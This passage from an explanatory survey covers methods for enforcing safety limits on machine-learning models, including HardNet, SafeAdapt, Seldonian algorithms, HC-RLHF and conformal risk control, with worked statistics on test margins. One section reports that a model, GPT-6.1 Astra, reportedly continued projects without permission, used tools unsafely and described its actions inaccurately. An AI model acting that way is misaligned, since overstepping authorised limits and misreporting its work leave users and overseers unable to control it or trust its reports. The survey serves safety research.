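Many networks output numbers, such as a steering angle and a braking force. A developer can add a final layer that moves any forbidden output to an allowed one. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) does this for linear limits, which restrict a weighted sum of the outputs.

For an output y and a limit a·y ≤ b, where a contains the weights, the layer returns

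y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

Here ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that a network's first output must be at least as large as its second, and that the network proposes (3, 5). The layer works as follows:

1. Write the limit as −y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0, so that a = (−1, 1) and b = 0.
2. Calculate the excess over the limit, which is −3 + 5 = 2.
3. Divide the excess by ‖a‖² = (−1)² + 1² = 2, which gives 1.
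4. Subtract 1 × (−1, 1) from the output. The result is (4, 4), the nearest allowed point.

If the network had proposed (5, 3), the excess would have been negative. The formula replaces negative values with zero, so the output would have stayed (5, 3). The limit can also depend on the network's input. For example, a car's maximum speed could depend on the road.

The layer is part of the network during training, so the network learns with the correction in place. HardNet can also enforce several limits at once with a similar formula. For example, with two outputs, it can keep up to two weighted sums of them each between a lower and an upper bound. The formula works only if at least one set of output values meets all the limits and no weighted sum is a combination of the others.

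### What the approximation theorem covers

A *universal approximation theorem* shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any function in some broad class as closely as desired. Min and Azizan prove a version for networks with their layer. If ordinary networks can approximate every function in a class, then networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that obeys the limits.

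With one limit, the layer moves an output to the nearest allowed point, which never takes it further from any other allowed point. If the right answer is (4.5, 4), the proposal (3, 5) misses it by about 1.8 and the corrected output (4, 4) misses it by 0.5. A network that is close to an allowed function therefore stays at least as close after the correction. With several limits, the layer may not move the output to the nearest point, but Min and Azizan show that the error after correction still shrinks to zero as the original network improves.

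The theorem rules out any extra loss of capability from the layer itself, but the limits can still reduce capability. If a developer sets a car's top speed at 30 when 50 would be safe, the theorem guarantees only that some network comes close to the best way of driving at 30 or below. If the limit is too high, the car can still drive at unsafe speeds even though the layer enforces the limit exactly.

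The theorem also does not show that training will find the good network, or how large that network has to be. The layer can make training harder. In the example above, the proposals (3, 5) and (2, 6) both become (4, 4), so they get the same loss even though (2, 6) is further from the permitted region. The loss therefore gives no signal to move such a proposal back towards the boundary, though training can still move the corrected output along the boundary.

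### Measured costs of the output layer

Correct limits can improve accuracy by supplying information that the data lack. Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points from a curve between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2, with limits covering the whole test range. The average squared error was 0.16 with HardNet, 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for a network trained with a penalty for breaking the limits. Wrong limits would have forced errors onto the parts of the curve without training data.

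In another experiment, networks learned to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. The cost in the table combines deviation from the target with control effort, so lower is better.

| Method | Control cost | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 421.92 | 118.92 |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480.10 | 3.95 |
| HardNet | 518.85 | 0 |
| Safety filter on an existing controller | 948.32 | 0 |

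HardNet's cost was about 8% higher than the penalised network's and 23% higher than the plain network's. Some of that difference may come from limits that were stricter than necessary. In the simulated journey Min and Azizan illustrate, the penalised network appears to avoid both obstacles but still violates the limits, which include a safety margin. With a smaller margin, HardNet might have had a lower cost without hitting anything.

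The last method in the table takes a controller that was not designed to avoid obstacles and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. Both this method and HardNet had zero violations, but HardNet's cost was 45% lower, probably because it could plan a route that took the limits into account. Adding a safety filter to a finished system may therefore reduce performance more than training with the limits in place.

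HardNet also took 44% longer to train than the plain network in the steering task, and about 17 times as long in a test on difficult optimisation problems with 100 variables. Once trained on those problems, it found allowed solutions about 1% worse than those of a conventional solver, in 7 milliseconds instead of 1.2 seconds.

Min and Azizan's limits apply to one output at a time. In the steering task, a separate mathematical argument showed that obeying the limit at every moment would keep the vehicle safe for the whole journey. This argument required known equations of motion.

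### Keeping parameters inside a certified box

A boundary around the parameters can protect a safe model from later training. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, start with a policy that is safe on one task and adapt it to another. Their method keeps the policy safe on the original task throughout, and needs no shield while the agent is running. It has three stages:

1. List every state of the original task in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions in that state.
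2. Find the largest box around the current parameters in which every policy provably chooses safe actions in all the listed states. The box gives each parameter an interval.
3. Train on the new task, and after each update move any parameter that has left its interval back to the nearest end. If a parameter may lie between 0.75 and 0.85 and an update takes it to 0.90, the method resets it to 0.85.

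The box contains infinitely many policies, so Anisimov and colleagues calculate with ranges instead of testing each policy. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. They pass such ranges through each layer to get a lower bound on the probability of safe actions. The ranges become looser in deeper networks, which makes the certified box smaller than it could be.

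The method also needs a differentiable score, so Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability that a policy gives to safe actions. If a state has n safe actions and their total probability exceeds n/(1 + n), the most likely action must be safe.

With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If together they have more than 2/3 of the probability, at least one of them has more than 1/3. Less than 1/3 remains for the unsafe actions combined, so no unsafe action can be the most likely. At exactly 2/3 the guarantee fails, because two safe actions and one unsafe action could each have probability 1/3.

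A score below the threshold does not prove that a policy is unsafe. Suppose a policy gives one unsafe action a probability of 0.4 and splits the remaining 0.6 between two safe actions. If the split is 0.5 and 0.1, the most likely action is safe. If it is 0.3 and 0.3, the most likely action is unsafe. The test rejects both policies, so it excludes some that would have been acceptable.

Anisimov and colleagues use the same threshold in every state, based on the state with the most safe actions, which excludes more than necessary. If that state has three safe actions, the threshold is 3/4 everywhere, even in states with only one, where 1/2 would be enough. A separate threshold for each state could allow a larger box without weakening the guarantee.

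### Safety and reward with SafeAdapt

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes, and the holes move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples on a 5 × 5 grid and avoids poisoned ones. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), a form of regularisation that penalises changes to important parameters. The results are averages over ten runs.

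| Game and method | Original task: dangerous states handled safely | Original task: safe runs | Original task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
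| Unrestricted training | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On these games, SafeAdapt kept the policy safe on the original task and lost no reward on the new one. EWC's penalty discouraged unsafe changes but did not prevent them. On Frozen Lake, the agent acted safely in 94% of dangerous states, but only 60% of runs were safe because it could repeatedly pass through a state that it handled badly.

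The box keeps the policy safe on the original task but doesn't preserve its performance there. On Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's reward on the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, exactly as it did with unrestricted training. Performance on the new task could also suffer if the box contained no good policy for it. On an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt remained completely safe on the original task but did slightly worse than the other methods on the new one. Anisimov and colleagues used the same network for every grid size, so a larger network might have avoided this loss.

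The guarantee does not cover hazards in the new task. In Frozen Lake, a certified policy could avoid all the old holes and fall into a new one. The guarantee also depends on the agent always taking its most likely action. If the agent samples from its action probabilities instead, it could still choose an unsafe action almost a third of the time in a certified state with two safe actions. Language models often sample their next word this way, so the same threshold would give them little protection.

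### Whether anyone can write the specification

All three methods require someone to state what is allowed. A common objection is that nobody can fully specify what people want, and a theorem by Marklund and colleagues seems to strengthen it. Under the theorem's assumptions, a very capable agent may need billions of bits of information about human preferences to avoid a catastrophe, far more than a person can write down in a safety rule.

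One reply is that the permitted set only needs to exclude critical failures, not describe good behaviour. For driving, Alshiekh and colleagues use fixed rules to make the car stop at red lights and stay in the correct lane, while the agent learns how smoothly or quickly a particular passenger likes to travel. Like Christiano's idea of acceptable behaviour, the rules set a minimum standard and leave the rest to the reward.

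We can call a state-action pair *critical* if taking that action in that state could make a later failure unavoidable. Opening the tank's valve at 94 litres is critical, because the tank can then overflow whatever the agent does next. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof implies that an agent that starts in a safe state and avoids every critical pair never fails, provided the environment behaves as the model allows. They also show that the shield blocks only critical pairs, so excluding these pairs leaves every safe policy available.

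The critical set can be much easier to describe than a complete goal. The 4 × 4 Frozen Lake grid has 16 squares and four moves, so a designer can label every square-move pair as safe or unsafe with 64 bits, without specifying the best route. Anisimov and colleagues argue that engineers can often name forbidden pairs without knowing exactly how the environment works, for example by ruling out a move towards an adjacent hole.

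However, such labels are enough only if danger is visible one step ahead. A car travelling fast towards a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so forbidding only the final step over it comes too late to save the car. Anisimov and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every dangerous state still has a safe action. A shield handles them by working backwards from the cliff, but it needs a model of how quickly the car can stop. If such a model exists, the designer can write a short list of failures and let a computer find the critical pairs.

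The reply also assumes that failures are few or easy to describe. In Marklund and colleagues' model, a highly capable agent can bring about a vast number of outcomes, most of which are bad in unrelated ways. Excluding the failures would then be nearly as hard as describing everything people want. A strong optimiser could obey every rule and still find a harmful outcome that nobody thought to forbid. A permitted set based on known failures is therefore safer when combined with a limit on how hard the agent optimises, such as a KL penalty.

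### How far the reply reaches for language models

For a language model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. Nobody can list the dangerous ones, as SafeAdapt requires, or compute a shield by examining them all.

Developers can exclude some failures that depend only on the form of the text. For example, they can stop a chatbot from using a particular curse word by setting the probability of any token that would complete it to zero. But most harm depends on meaning, and a model can express the same dangerous instructions in different words, in another language or in code, so no list of forbidden tokens excludes them. A linear limit on the network's outputs has the same problem, because it applies to the scores of individual tokens, not the meaning of a whole answer.

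A permitted set is easier to specify when a language model acts through a small set of tools. Suppose a model handles refunds by calling a function that pays customers. A developer can block any payment above $100 and cap the total, so that many small payments cannot add up to a large loss. The developer can then check the safety rule using a few numbers, without interpreting the conversation.

That advantage disappears if the model can also run arbitrary programs, because it might send money through another service without calling the payment function. A cautious shield would have to block every program that could do this, including most useful ones, while a more permissive shield would no longer guarantee the limit. The developer can avoid this trade-off by withholding access to other payment systems, which takes away little capability if the job doesn't need them.

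When harm depends on what an answer means, developers usually have to train a classifier to recognise unacceptable answers. The permitted set then includes every answer the classifier accepts, even those it accepts by mistake. Developers can enforce this boundary exactly, but they can only find out how closely it matches the one they intended by testing the classifier on examples that people have judged.

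## Accepting a model only if it passes a statistical test

A developer can test a whole model on examples that people have judged, as with a classifier, and refuse to use it unless the results are good enough. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes training algorithms that include this refusal. The user sets a limit on some unwanted behaviour and the highest acceptable chance of getting a model that exceeds it. The algorithm returns a model only if data kept out of training support the claim that it is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

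Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Let D be the data, a(D) the model that algorithm a returns, and g a measure of unwanted behaviour that is above zero when a model exceeds the limit. The algorithm is Seldonian if

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

If a developer allows harmful answers to 5% of prompts, for example, g is the model's true rate of harmful answers minus 0.05. A finished model either meets the limit or does not, so the probability refers to the random sample of data, which affects which model the algorithm returns. With δ = 0.05, at most one run in 20 may return a model that exceeds the limit.

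A run that returns no model counts as a success. An algorithm that never returned a model would therefore be Seldonian, so users also need to know how often an algorithm returns a model and how well its models perform.

### The case against penalties and hand-written limits

Thomas and colleagues explain their approach with invented data on job applicants from two equally large groups. True aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and each applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate straight-line prediction is two thirds of the résumé score. On average, it predicts 0.67 for group A, which is 0.33 too low, and −0.67 for group B, which is 0.33 too high. The gap of 0.67 between these errors disadvantages group A, even though the data are balanced and the algorithm is not given applicants' groups.

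Suppose the user wants a gap of at most 0.1. With these averages, a prediction of 0.95 times the résumé score meets the limit, and its mean squared error is 0.91 instead of 0.67. The limit itself causes this loss of accuracy, so no method of fitting a straight line can avoid it.

A hand-written hard constraint would allow only lines with a gap of 0.1 or less. But the user has a sample of 1,000 applicants, not the true averages, so they can't be certain which lines satisfy it. Thomas and colleagues accept that hard constraints work where someone knows the problem in enough detail, as with controllers that keep a system out of a listed set of unsafe states.

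A penalty on the gap has the tuning problem that Ramirez and colleagues described. In the applicant example, halving the suitable weight left much more discrimination than intended, and doubling it made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. Finding the suitable weight took further analysis with data that a real user would not have. A limit of 0.1 on the gap is in the same units as the predictions, so a user can choose it without analysis.

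Even a well-chosen weight does not protect against an unlucky sample. A line may produce no gap among the applicants in the data but a large one among new applicants, and a penalty method returns a line no matter how little data it has. Adjusting the weight during training, as Safe RLHF does, removes the need to guess it but leaves this risk.

### Grades and insulin

In one test, Thomas and colleagues predicted university grades from nine entrance exams, using the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Three standard methods favoured men over women by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points on a four-point scale. A Seldonian method with a limit of 0.05 reduced the gap to 0.03, with slightly less accurate predictions overall. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04.

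The 2019 *Science* version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, also covers five definitions of fairness for predicting whether a student's grades will average above 3.0. The Seldonian method kept to the chosen limit in all trials without a significant loss of accuracy. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one of the five definitions.

In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A new dosing policy must not cause more low blood sugar than the current one. A standard algorithm often returned policies that broke this limit, although its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned one in 200 trials, and it found improvements after one to five months of data. Until then, the person could stay on the current policy. Thomas and colleagues think their approach best suits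 cases where an existing system can stay in place if the algorithm finds no solution.

### How HC-RLHF tests a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this approach to language models under the name HC-RLHF. It keeps Safe RLHF's reward model for helpfulness and cost model for harm, and works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set. In one of the experiments, these had 72,000 and 4,000 prompts.
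2. Train a candidate model to be as helpful as possible while its average cost, plus a safety margin, stays at or below a limit τ.
3. Have the candidate answer the test prompts, and score each answer with the cost model.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the candidate's true average cost, which is the measured average plus t × s/√m. Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the confidence level.
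5. Return the candidate if the upper bound is at or below τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The experiments used δ = 0.1, which makes t about 1.28 for 4,000 prompts. If the costs have a standard deviation of 3, the margin in step 4 is 1.28 × 3/√4,000, or about 0.06. With τ = 0, a candidate with a measured average of −0.10 has an upper bound of −0.04 and passes. A candidate with an average of −0.03 has an upper bound of 0.03 and fails, even though its measured average is within the limit.

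The test prompts must stay out of training because, among the many versions of a model that training searches through, some will look safe on the training data by luck. The larger margin in step 2 allows for this. If each training batch contained 128 answers (32 on each of the four processors), the reported settings would give a margin of about half a standard deviation, roughly 25 times the margin in the final test. The training target is therefore well below the limit, which makes "No Solution Found" less likely but could also make the model more cautious than the rule requires.

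### Pass rates and helpfulness

The researchers trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest, resampling 1,000 prompts for each run. All 30 candidates passed the test, and none exceeded the limit when checked on a large separate set of prompts. If the true rate of unsafe results were 10%, the highest that δ = 0.1 allows, 30 runs without an unsafe result would happen only about 4% of the time.

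This result is consistent with the guarantee but provides little evidence that the safety test works, because the test never had to reject a candidate. Deliberately including unsafe candidates would have shown whether the test rejects them. The runs also drew their prompts from the same pool, so they were not fully independent.

The researchers ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B once at each of five cost limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Safe RLHF might have achieved a similar result if it had been trained with a lower limit than the one the model had to meet, since HC-RLHF's margin has much the same effect.

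Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which it chose each method's answer.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF preferred | Tie | Safe RLHF preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
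| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The differences in helpfulness are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. The differences in harmlessness are less certain, because a judge with no preference would produce a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 about 6% of the time.

The method with the stricter constraint was more helpful, which is surprising because a stricter constraint cannot raise the highest reward a model can reach. HC-RLHF must have benefited from something else in training, possibly its reinforcement-learning algorithm. It uses a variant of REINFORCE, whereas Dai and colleagues designed Safe RLHF around a different algorithm. Like the Safe RLHF experiments, this comparison included no unconstrained model trained in the same way, so it does not measure how much the constraint reduces capability.

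### What the margin costs

Any test on a finite sample needs a margin between the measured rate of harm and the limit. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a margin that is valid for any distribution of results between 0 and 1, provided the test cases are independent. With m cases, the true average exceeds the measured average by at least

√(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

with probability at most δ. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0. A test with 1,000 cases then needs a margin of √(3.0/2,000), or about 0.039, and one with 10,000 cases needs about 0.012.

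For a rule that allows harmful answers to 5% of prompts, the table shows the highest measured rate at which a model can pass. The last column uses an exact binomial test, which is designed for results that are either harmful or harmless.

| Test cases | Hoeffding margin (percentage points) | Highest passing rate, Hoeffding | Highest passing rate, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | none | 1% |
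| 1,000 | 3.9 | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 4.6% | 4.9% |

A model with a true rate of 3% satisfies the rule, but it would almost never pass the Hoeffding test with 1,000 cases. To pass nine times in ten, a model needs a true rate of about 0.8%. If lowering the rate from 3% to 0.8% makes the model refuse more harmless requests, those extra refusals are due to the test rather than the safety rule. With 10,000 cases, the 3% model would almost always pass.

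A more suitable test can help as much as more data. With 1,000 cases, the binomial test allows 38 harmful answers, while Hoeffding's inequality allows 11. Thomas and colleagues found a larger difference in the applicant example. Their algorithm needed about 500,000 applicants before it usually returned a solution when it used Hoeffding's inequality, but only about 1,500 when it used Student's t-test, which HC-RLHF uses in step 4.

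The t-test gives a smaller margin because it estimates how much the results vary, but it assumes that their average is normally distributed. With large samples this is often nearly true, but it is rarely exact. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation *quasi-Seldonian*, and the tested version of HC-RLHF fits their definition. The HC-RLHF paper also describes a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the costs to have a known minimum and maximum.

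### Trying again after a failure

A developer whose model fails will probably change it and test again. Suppose ten models all exceed the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test on fresh data. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who released the first model to pass could truthfully say it passed a test at 95% confidence, but the error rate of the whole process would be above 5%. 40% is a worst case, since a model far above the limit has much less than a 5% chance of passing and some of the ten may be safe.

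The usual correction is to divide δ by the number of attempts. Thomas and colleagues do this in their insulin algorithm, which checks several candidate policies against the same data. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, the total chance of a false pass is at most 5%. But each attempt then needs a larger margin. With 10,000 cases, the Hoeffding margin grows from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and the highest rate of harmful answers that can pass falls from 3.8% to 3.4%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 5.1 points, so even a model with no harmful answers would fail a 5% limit.

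The correction does not work if a developer studies the failed test cases and trains on them. The next model may handle those prompts well but be no safer on others, so it needs a test on new prompts. Good test prompts are expensive to collect, so developers have a reason to reuse them. To judge how much to trust a pass, a reader therefore needs to know how many models the developer tested and whether anyone used earlier results to improve later models.

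### Errors in the harm score

The guarantee in HC-RLHF applies to the cost model's scores. If the cost model misses 40% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, a model whose answers are harmful 5% of the time will have a measured rate of about 3%. A larger test makes this estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. To find the error, developers need people to judge a sample of the answers, including some that the cost model rated as harmless.

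HC-RLHF's limit on average cost is also hard to interpret, because its cost model learns only from comparisons in which one answer is more harmful than another. Adding 5 to every score would leave every comparison unchanged, so these data do not determine which score separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Safe RLHF fixed the zero point by also training on safety labels, but HC-RLHF omits this step. An average cost below zero therefore does not show that a typical answer is harmless. Developers could set a meaningful limit by having people label some answers and finding the score above which most are harmful.

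### New users and rare disasters

The HC-RLHF paper says its guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in testing and in use. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary prompts and 30% of hostile ones. If 5% of the test prompts are hostile, its overall rate is 2.45%, and it could pass a 5% limit. If hostile users then make up 20% of the traffic, the rate rises to 6.8% even though the model is the same. A developer could test each kind of prompt separately, but would need enough cases of each, and hostile users can invent kinds the developer hasn't tested.

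A limit on average cost is also unreliable when harm is rare and severe. Suppose nearly every answer has a cost of −1, but one in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000. The true average is about 1, which breaks a limit of 0. A test with 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of including no severe answers. In that case, every measured cost is −1, the standard deviation is zero, and the t-test adds no margin. The unsafe model therefore passes two times in three, although δ was supposed to limit this error to one in ten. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid, but its margin is about 339 because the costs range from −1 to 20,000, so no model could pass.

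*SMC-ES* (2026), a method for producing control policies, limits how often failures happen instead of their average cost. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of scenarios involve a safety violation or a total reward below a stated minimum. Users therefore also learn how well they can expect the policy to perform. Like any limit on a failure rate, the rule does not account for how severe each failure is.

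Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach does not address unwanted behaviour that the user never considered.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a comparable decision in September 2026, though without a published statistical test. After internal tests, it dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user's permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Both articles draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report, which did not identify the two evaluations.

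The decision denies users a capability improvement for now. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Persistence may be particularly hard to combine with staying within authorised limits, since a model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task has more chances to try one that nobody approved.

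Like a Seldonian algorithm, OpenAI tested a finished candidate model and released nothing when it failed. It also had an earlier model to fall back on, as the simulated patient had a current insulin policy. But the reports give no numerical limit, number of test cases or confidence level, so outsiders cannot calculate how often OpenAI's process would approve an unsafe model or reject a safe one. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI set its standard before seeing the results.

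Those details will matter more if OpenAI retrains the model and tests it again. If the model passed on new test cases, against a standard fixed in advance, that would be good evidence that the behaviour had improved. Reusing the same cases through several rounds of adjustment would make a pass much weaker evidence, because the model might have learned to handle little beyond those cases.

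## Testing a property by sampling

Seldonian algorithms use a sample of a model's behaviour to decide whether to return the model. A model can pass such a test and still misbehave on inputs outside the sample. *Property testing*, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies what a small number of checks can establish about a function too large to examine completely.

### What a tester promises

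Suppose a car's driving model sets a top speed for each of ten equally common levels of rain, and the speed must never rise as the rain gets heavier. The *property* is the set of all functions that obey this rule. One model sets speeds of 100, 95, 90, 85, 80, 90, 70, 65, 60 and 50. It breaks the rule at the sixth level, but lowering that speed from 90 to 75 would fix it.

The model's *distance* from the property is the smallest share of inputs whose outputs must change for the property to hold, here 0.1. In general, the distance between two functions f and g is the probability that f(X) differs from g(X) for an input X drawn from a distribution D. The distance from f to a property is its distance to the nearest function that has the property. If that distance exceeds ε, f is *ε-far* from the property. The distance does not depend on the size of each error, so a speed of 900 at the sixth level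 would also give 0.1.

A *tester* checks the function at a few random inputs and then accepts or rejects it. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* gives the standard definition of a tester with one-sided error:

- It always accepts a function that has the property.
- It accepts a function that is ε-far from the property with probability at most 1/3.

The tester needs few checks because it gives no guarantee about a function that lacks the property but is within ε of it. If a function breaks the rule on one input in a billion, a few checks will almost never distinguish it from a perfect one, so ruling out such failures takes an exhaustive proof.

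### How many checks a test needs

The simplest rules, such as a rule against harmful answers, apply to each input separately. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its distance from the property is the share of prompts that get harmful answers. When that share is above ε, the chance that k random prompts all get harmless answers is less than (1 − ε)^k.

For ε = 0.1, 11 checks bring this chance below 1/3, and for ε = 0.01, 110 checks do. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. A model that gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts would pass the 11-check test 57% of the time. The definition allows this because the model's distance is below 0.1.

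Rules that relate one input to another can need many more checks. Suppose a prediction must not depend on a feature such as a person's gender or age. A tester can change that feature at random and reject the model if the prediction changes. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* gives a lower bound of ε² on the chance that one such comparison exposes an ε-far model. At that rate, 110 comparisons are enough for ε = 0.1, but ε = 0.01 takes about 11,000.

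The paper gives the same figure for rules like the one about rain, where the tester compares two random levels, but the figure is wrong for some functions. Suppose there are 1,000 levels of rain and the speeds fall steadily, except that the two speeds in each neighbouring pair (levels 1 and 2, levels 3 and 4, and so on) are swapped. At least 500 speeds would have to change to satisfy the rule, so the distance is 0.5 and, by the formula, about one comparison in four should find a violation. But a random comparison finds one only if it picks both members of a swapped pair, which happens about once in 1,000 tries.

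Comparing only neighbouring levels would expose this model about half the time. But it would nearly always miss a model whose speed rises sharply once, halfway along, and falls everywhere else. The number of checks needed depends on both ε and how the tester chooses its inputs.

### Intervals around a finished model

A developer may have a finished model that fails such a test and no means of retraining it. For models that predict a number, *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* widens each prediction f(X) into an interval from f(X) − λ⁻ to f(X) + λ⁺. The aim is to leave just enough room for a function that approximately has the property. The method works as follows:

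1. Choose a tester for intervals. If the output must never rise with some feature, the tester rejects when the whole interval at the higher value of the feature lies above the whole interval at the lower value.
2. Run the tester once on each of m calibration examples, which are data kept out of training.
3. Choose the narrowest intervals for which (rejections + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ α, where α is the rejection rate the developer will accept.

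With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the tester may reject at most 49 of them. This procedure, called *conformal risk control*, guarantees that the chance of rejecting a new example is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. The new example must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

A low rejection rate is not quite the same as being close to the property. To connect the two, let ρ(ε) be the lowest chance that one run of the tester rejects intervals that are ε-far. Intervals are ε-far if every function with the property falls outside them on more than a share ε of inputs. If the procedure produces such intervals with probability P, the overall rejection rate is at least P × ρ(ε). It is also at most α, and so

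P ≤ α/ρ(ε).

When ρ(ε) = ε² and α = 0.05, this limits the chance of 0.5-far intervals to 20% and of 0.3-far intervals to 56%. Below ε = 0.22 the bound is above 100% and gives no information. A developer can tighten the bound by combining 20 runs of the tester into one, which raises ρ(0.3) from 0.09 to 0.85 and lowers the bound there to about 6%. But 1,000 examples then provide only 50 combined tests, and at most one of them may reject, so the intervals may have to be much wider.

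The researchers tried the method on 9,568 records from a power plant, using a model built from decision trees to predict the plant's output. Output should fall as the exhaust vacuum rises. To compare accuracy, they turned the intervals back into single predictions by raising those the model made where the vacuum was low and lowering those it made where the vacuum was high.

| Model | Rejection rate | Mean squared error |
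|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 10.19 |
| Adjusted, α = 0.1 | 10% | 10.47 |
| Adjusted, α = 0.05 | 5% | 11.42 |
| Adjusted, α = 0.01 | 1% | 14.46 |
| Trained to obey the rule | 0% | 16.21 |

At α = 0.05, the adjustment increased the squared error by 12%, compared with 59% for a model trained to obey the rule everywhere. The researchers had not expected the adjusted model to be more accurate, especially since the constrained model had also trained on the calibration data. But the two models are not equally safe. Reducing the rejection rate from 5% to 1% added more than twice as much error as reducing it from 75% to 5%, so most of the added error came from removing the last few violations. The rejection rates apply to the intervals, and single predictions might break the rule more often.

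A larger model may need more correction than a smaller one. The paper analyses a simplified neural network trained on labels with a systematic error. Under the paper's assumptions, a network large enough to learn the error broke the rule, and more data with the same error did not help. Adding the constraint changed nothing for a network too small to learn the error, because it already satisfied the rule.

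### What a test without failures proves

For a rule against harmful answers, the tester's calculation also gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes m independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^m. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

1. (1 − p)^m = 0.05
2. m × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0
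3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/m.

If m tests find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.6/m at 99% confidence. For 10,000 such tests, the 95% limit is 0.03%, compared with 1.2 percentage points from Hoeffding's inequality. Even a failure rate below 0.03% could mean many failures in use, because language models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

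| Clean tests | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures per billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A model that passed all 10,000 tests could therefore fail up to 300,000 times if it answered a billion queries a day. Its true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

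The limit rises if the judge misses harmful answers, from 3/m to 5/m if it misses 40% of them. The test prompts must also be independent draws from the prompts users will send. Suppose a developer writes 100 templates and makes 100 variations of each. If the variations of a template always pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

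### From clean tests to long use

Developers often want to know how likely a model is to fail at least once while people use it. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger calculates this from the number of tests the model has passed. He assumes that the model fails at random, at the same rate in testing and in use, and that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing (a uniform prior).

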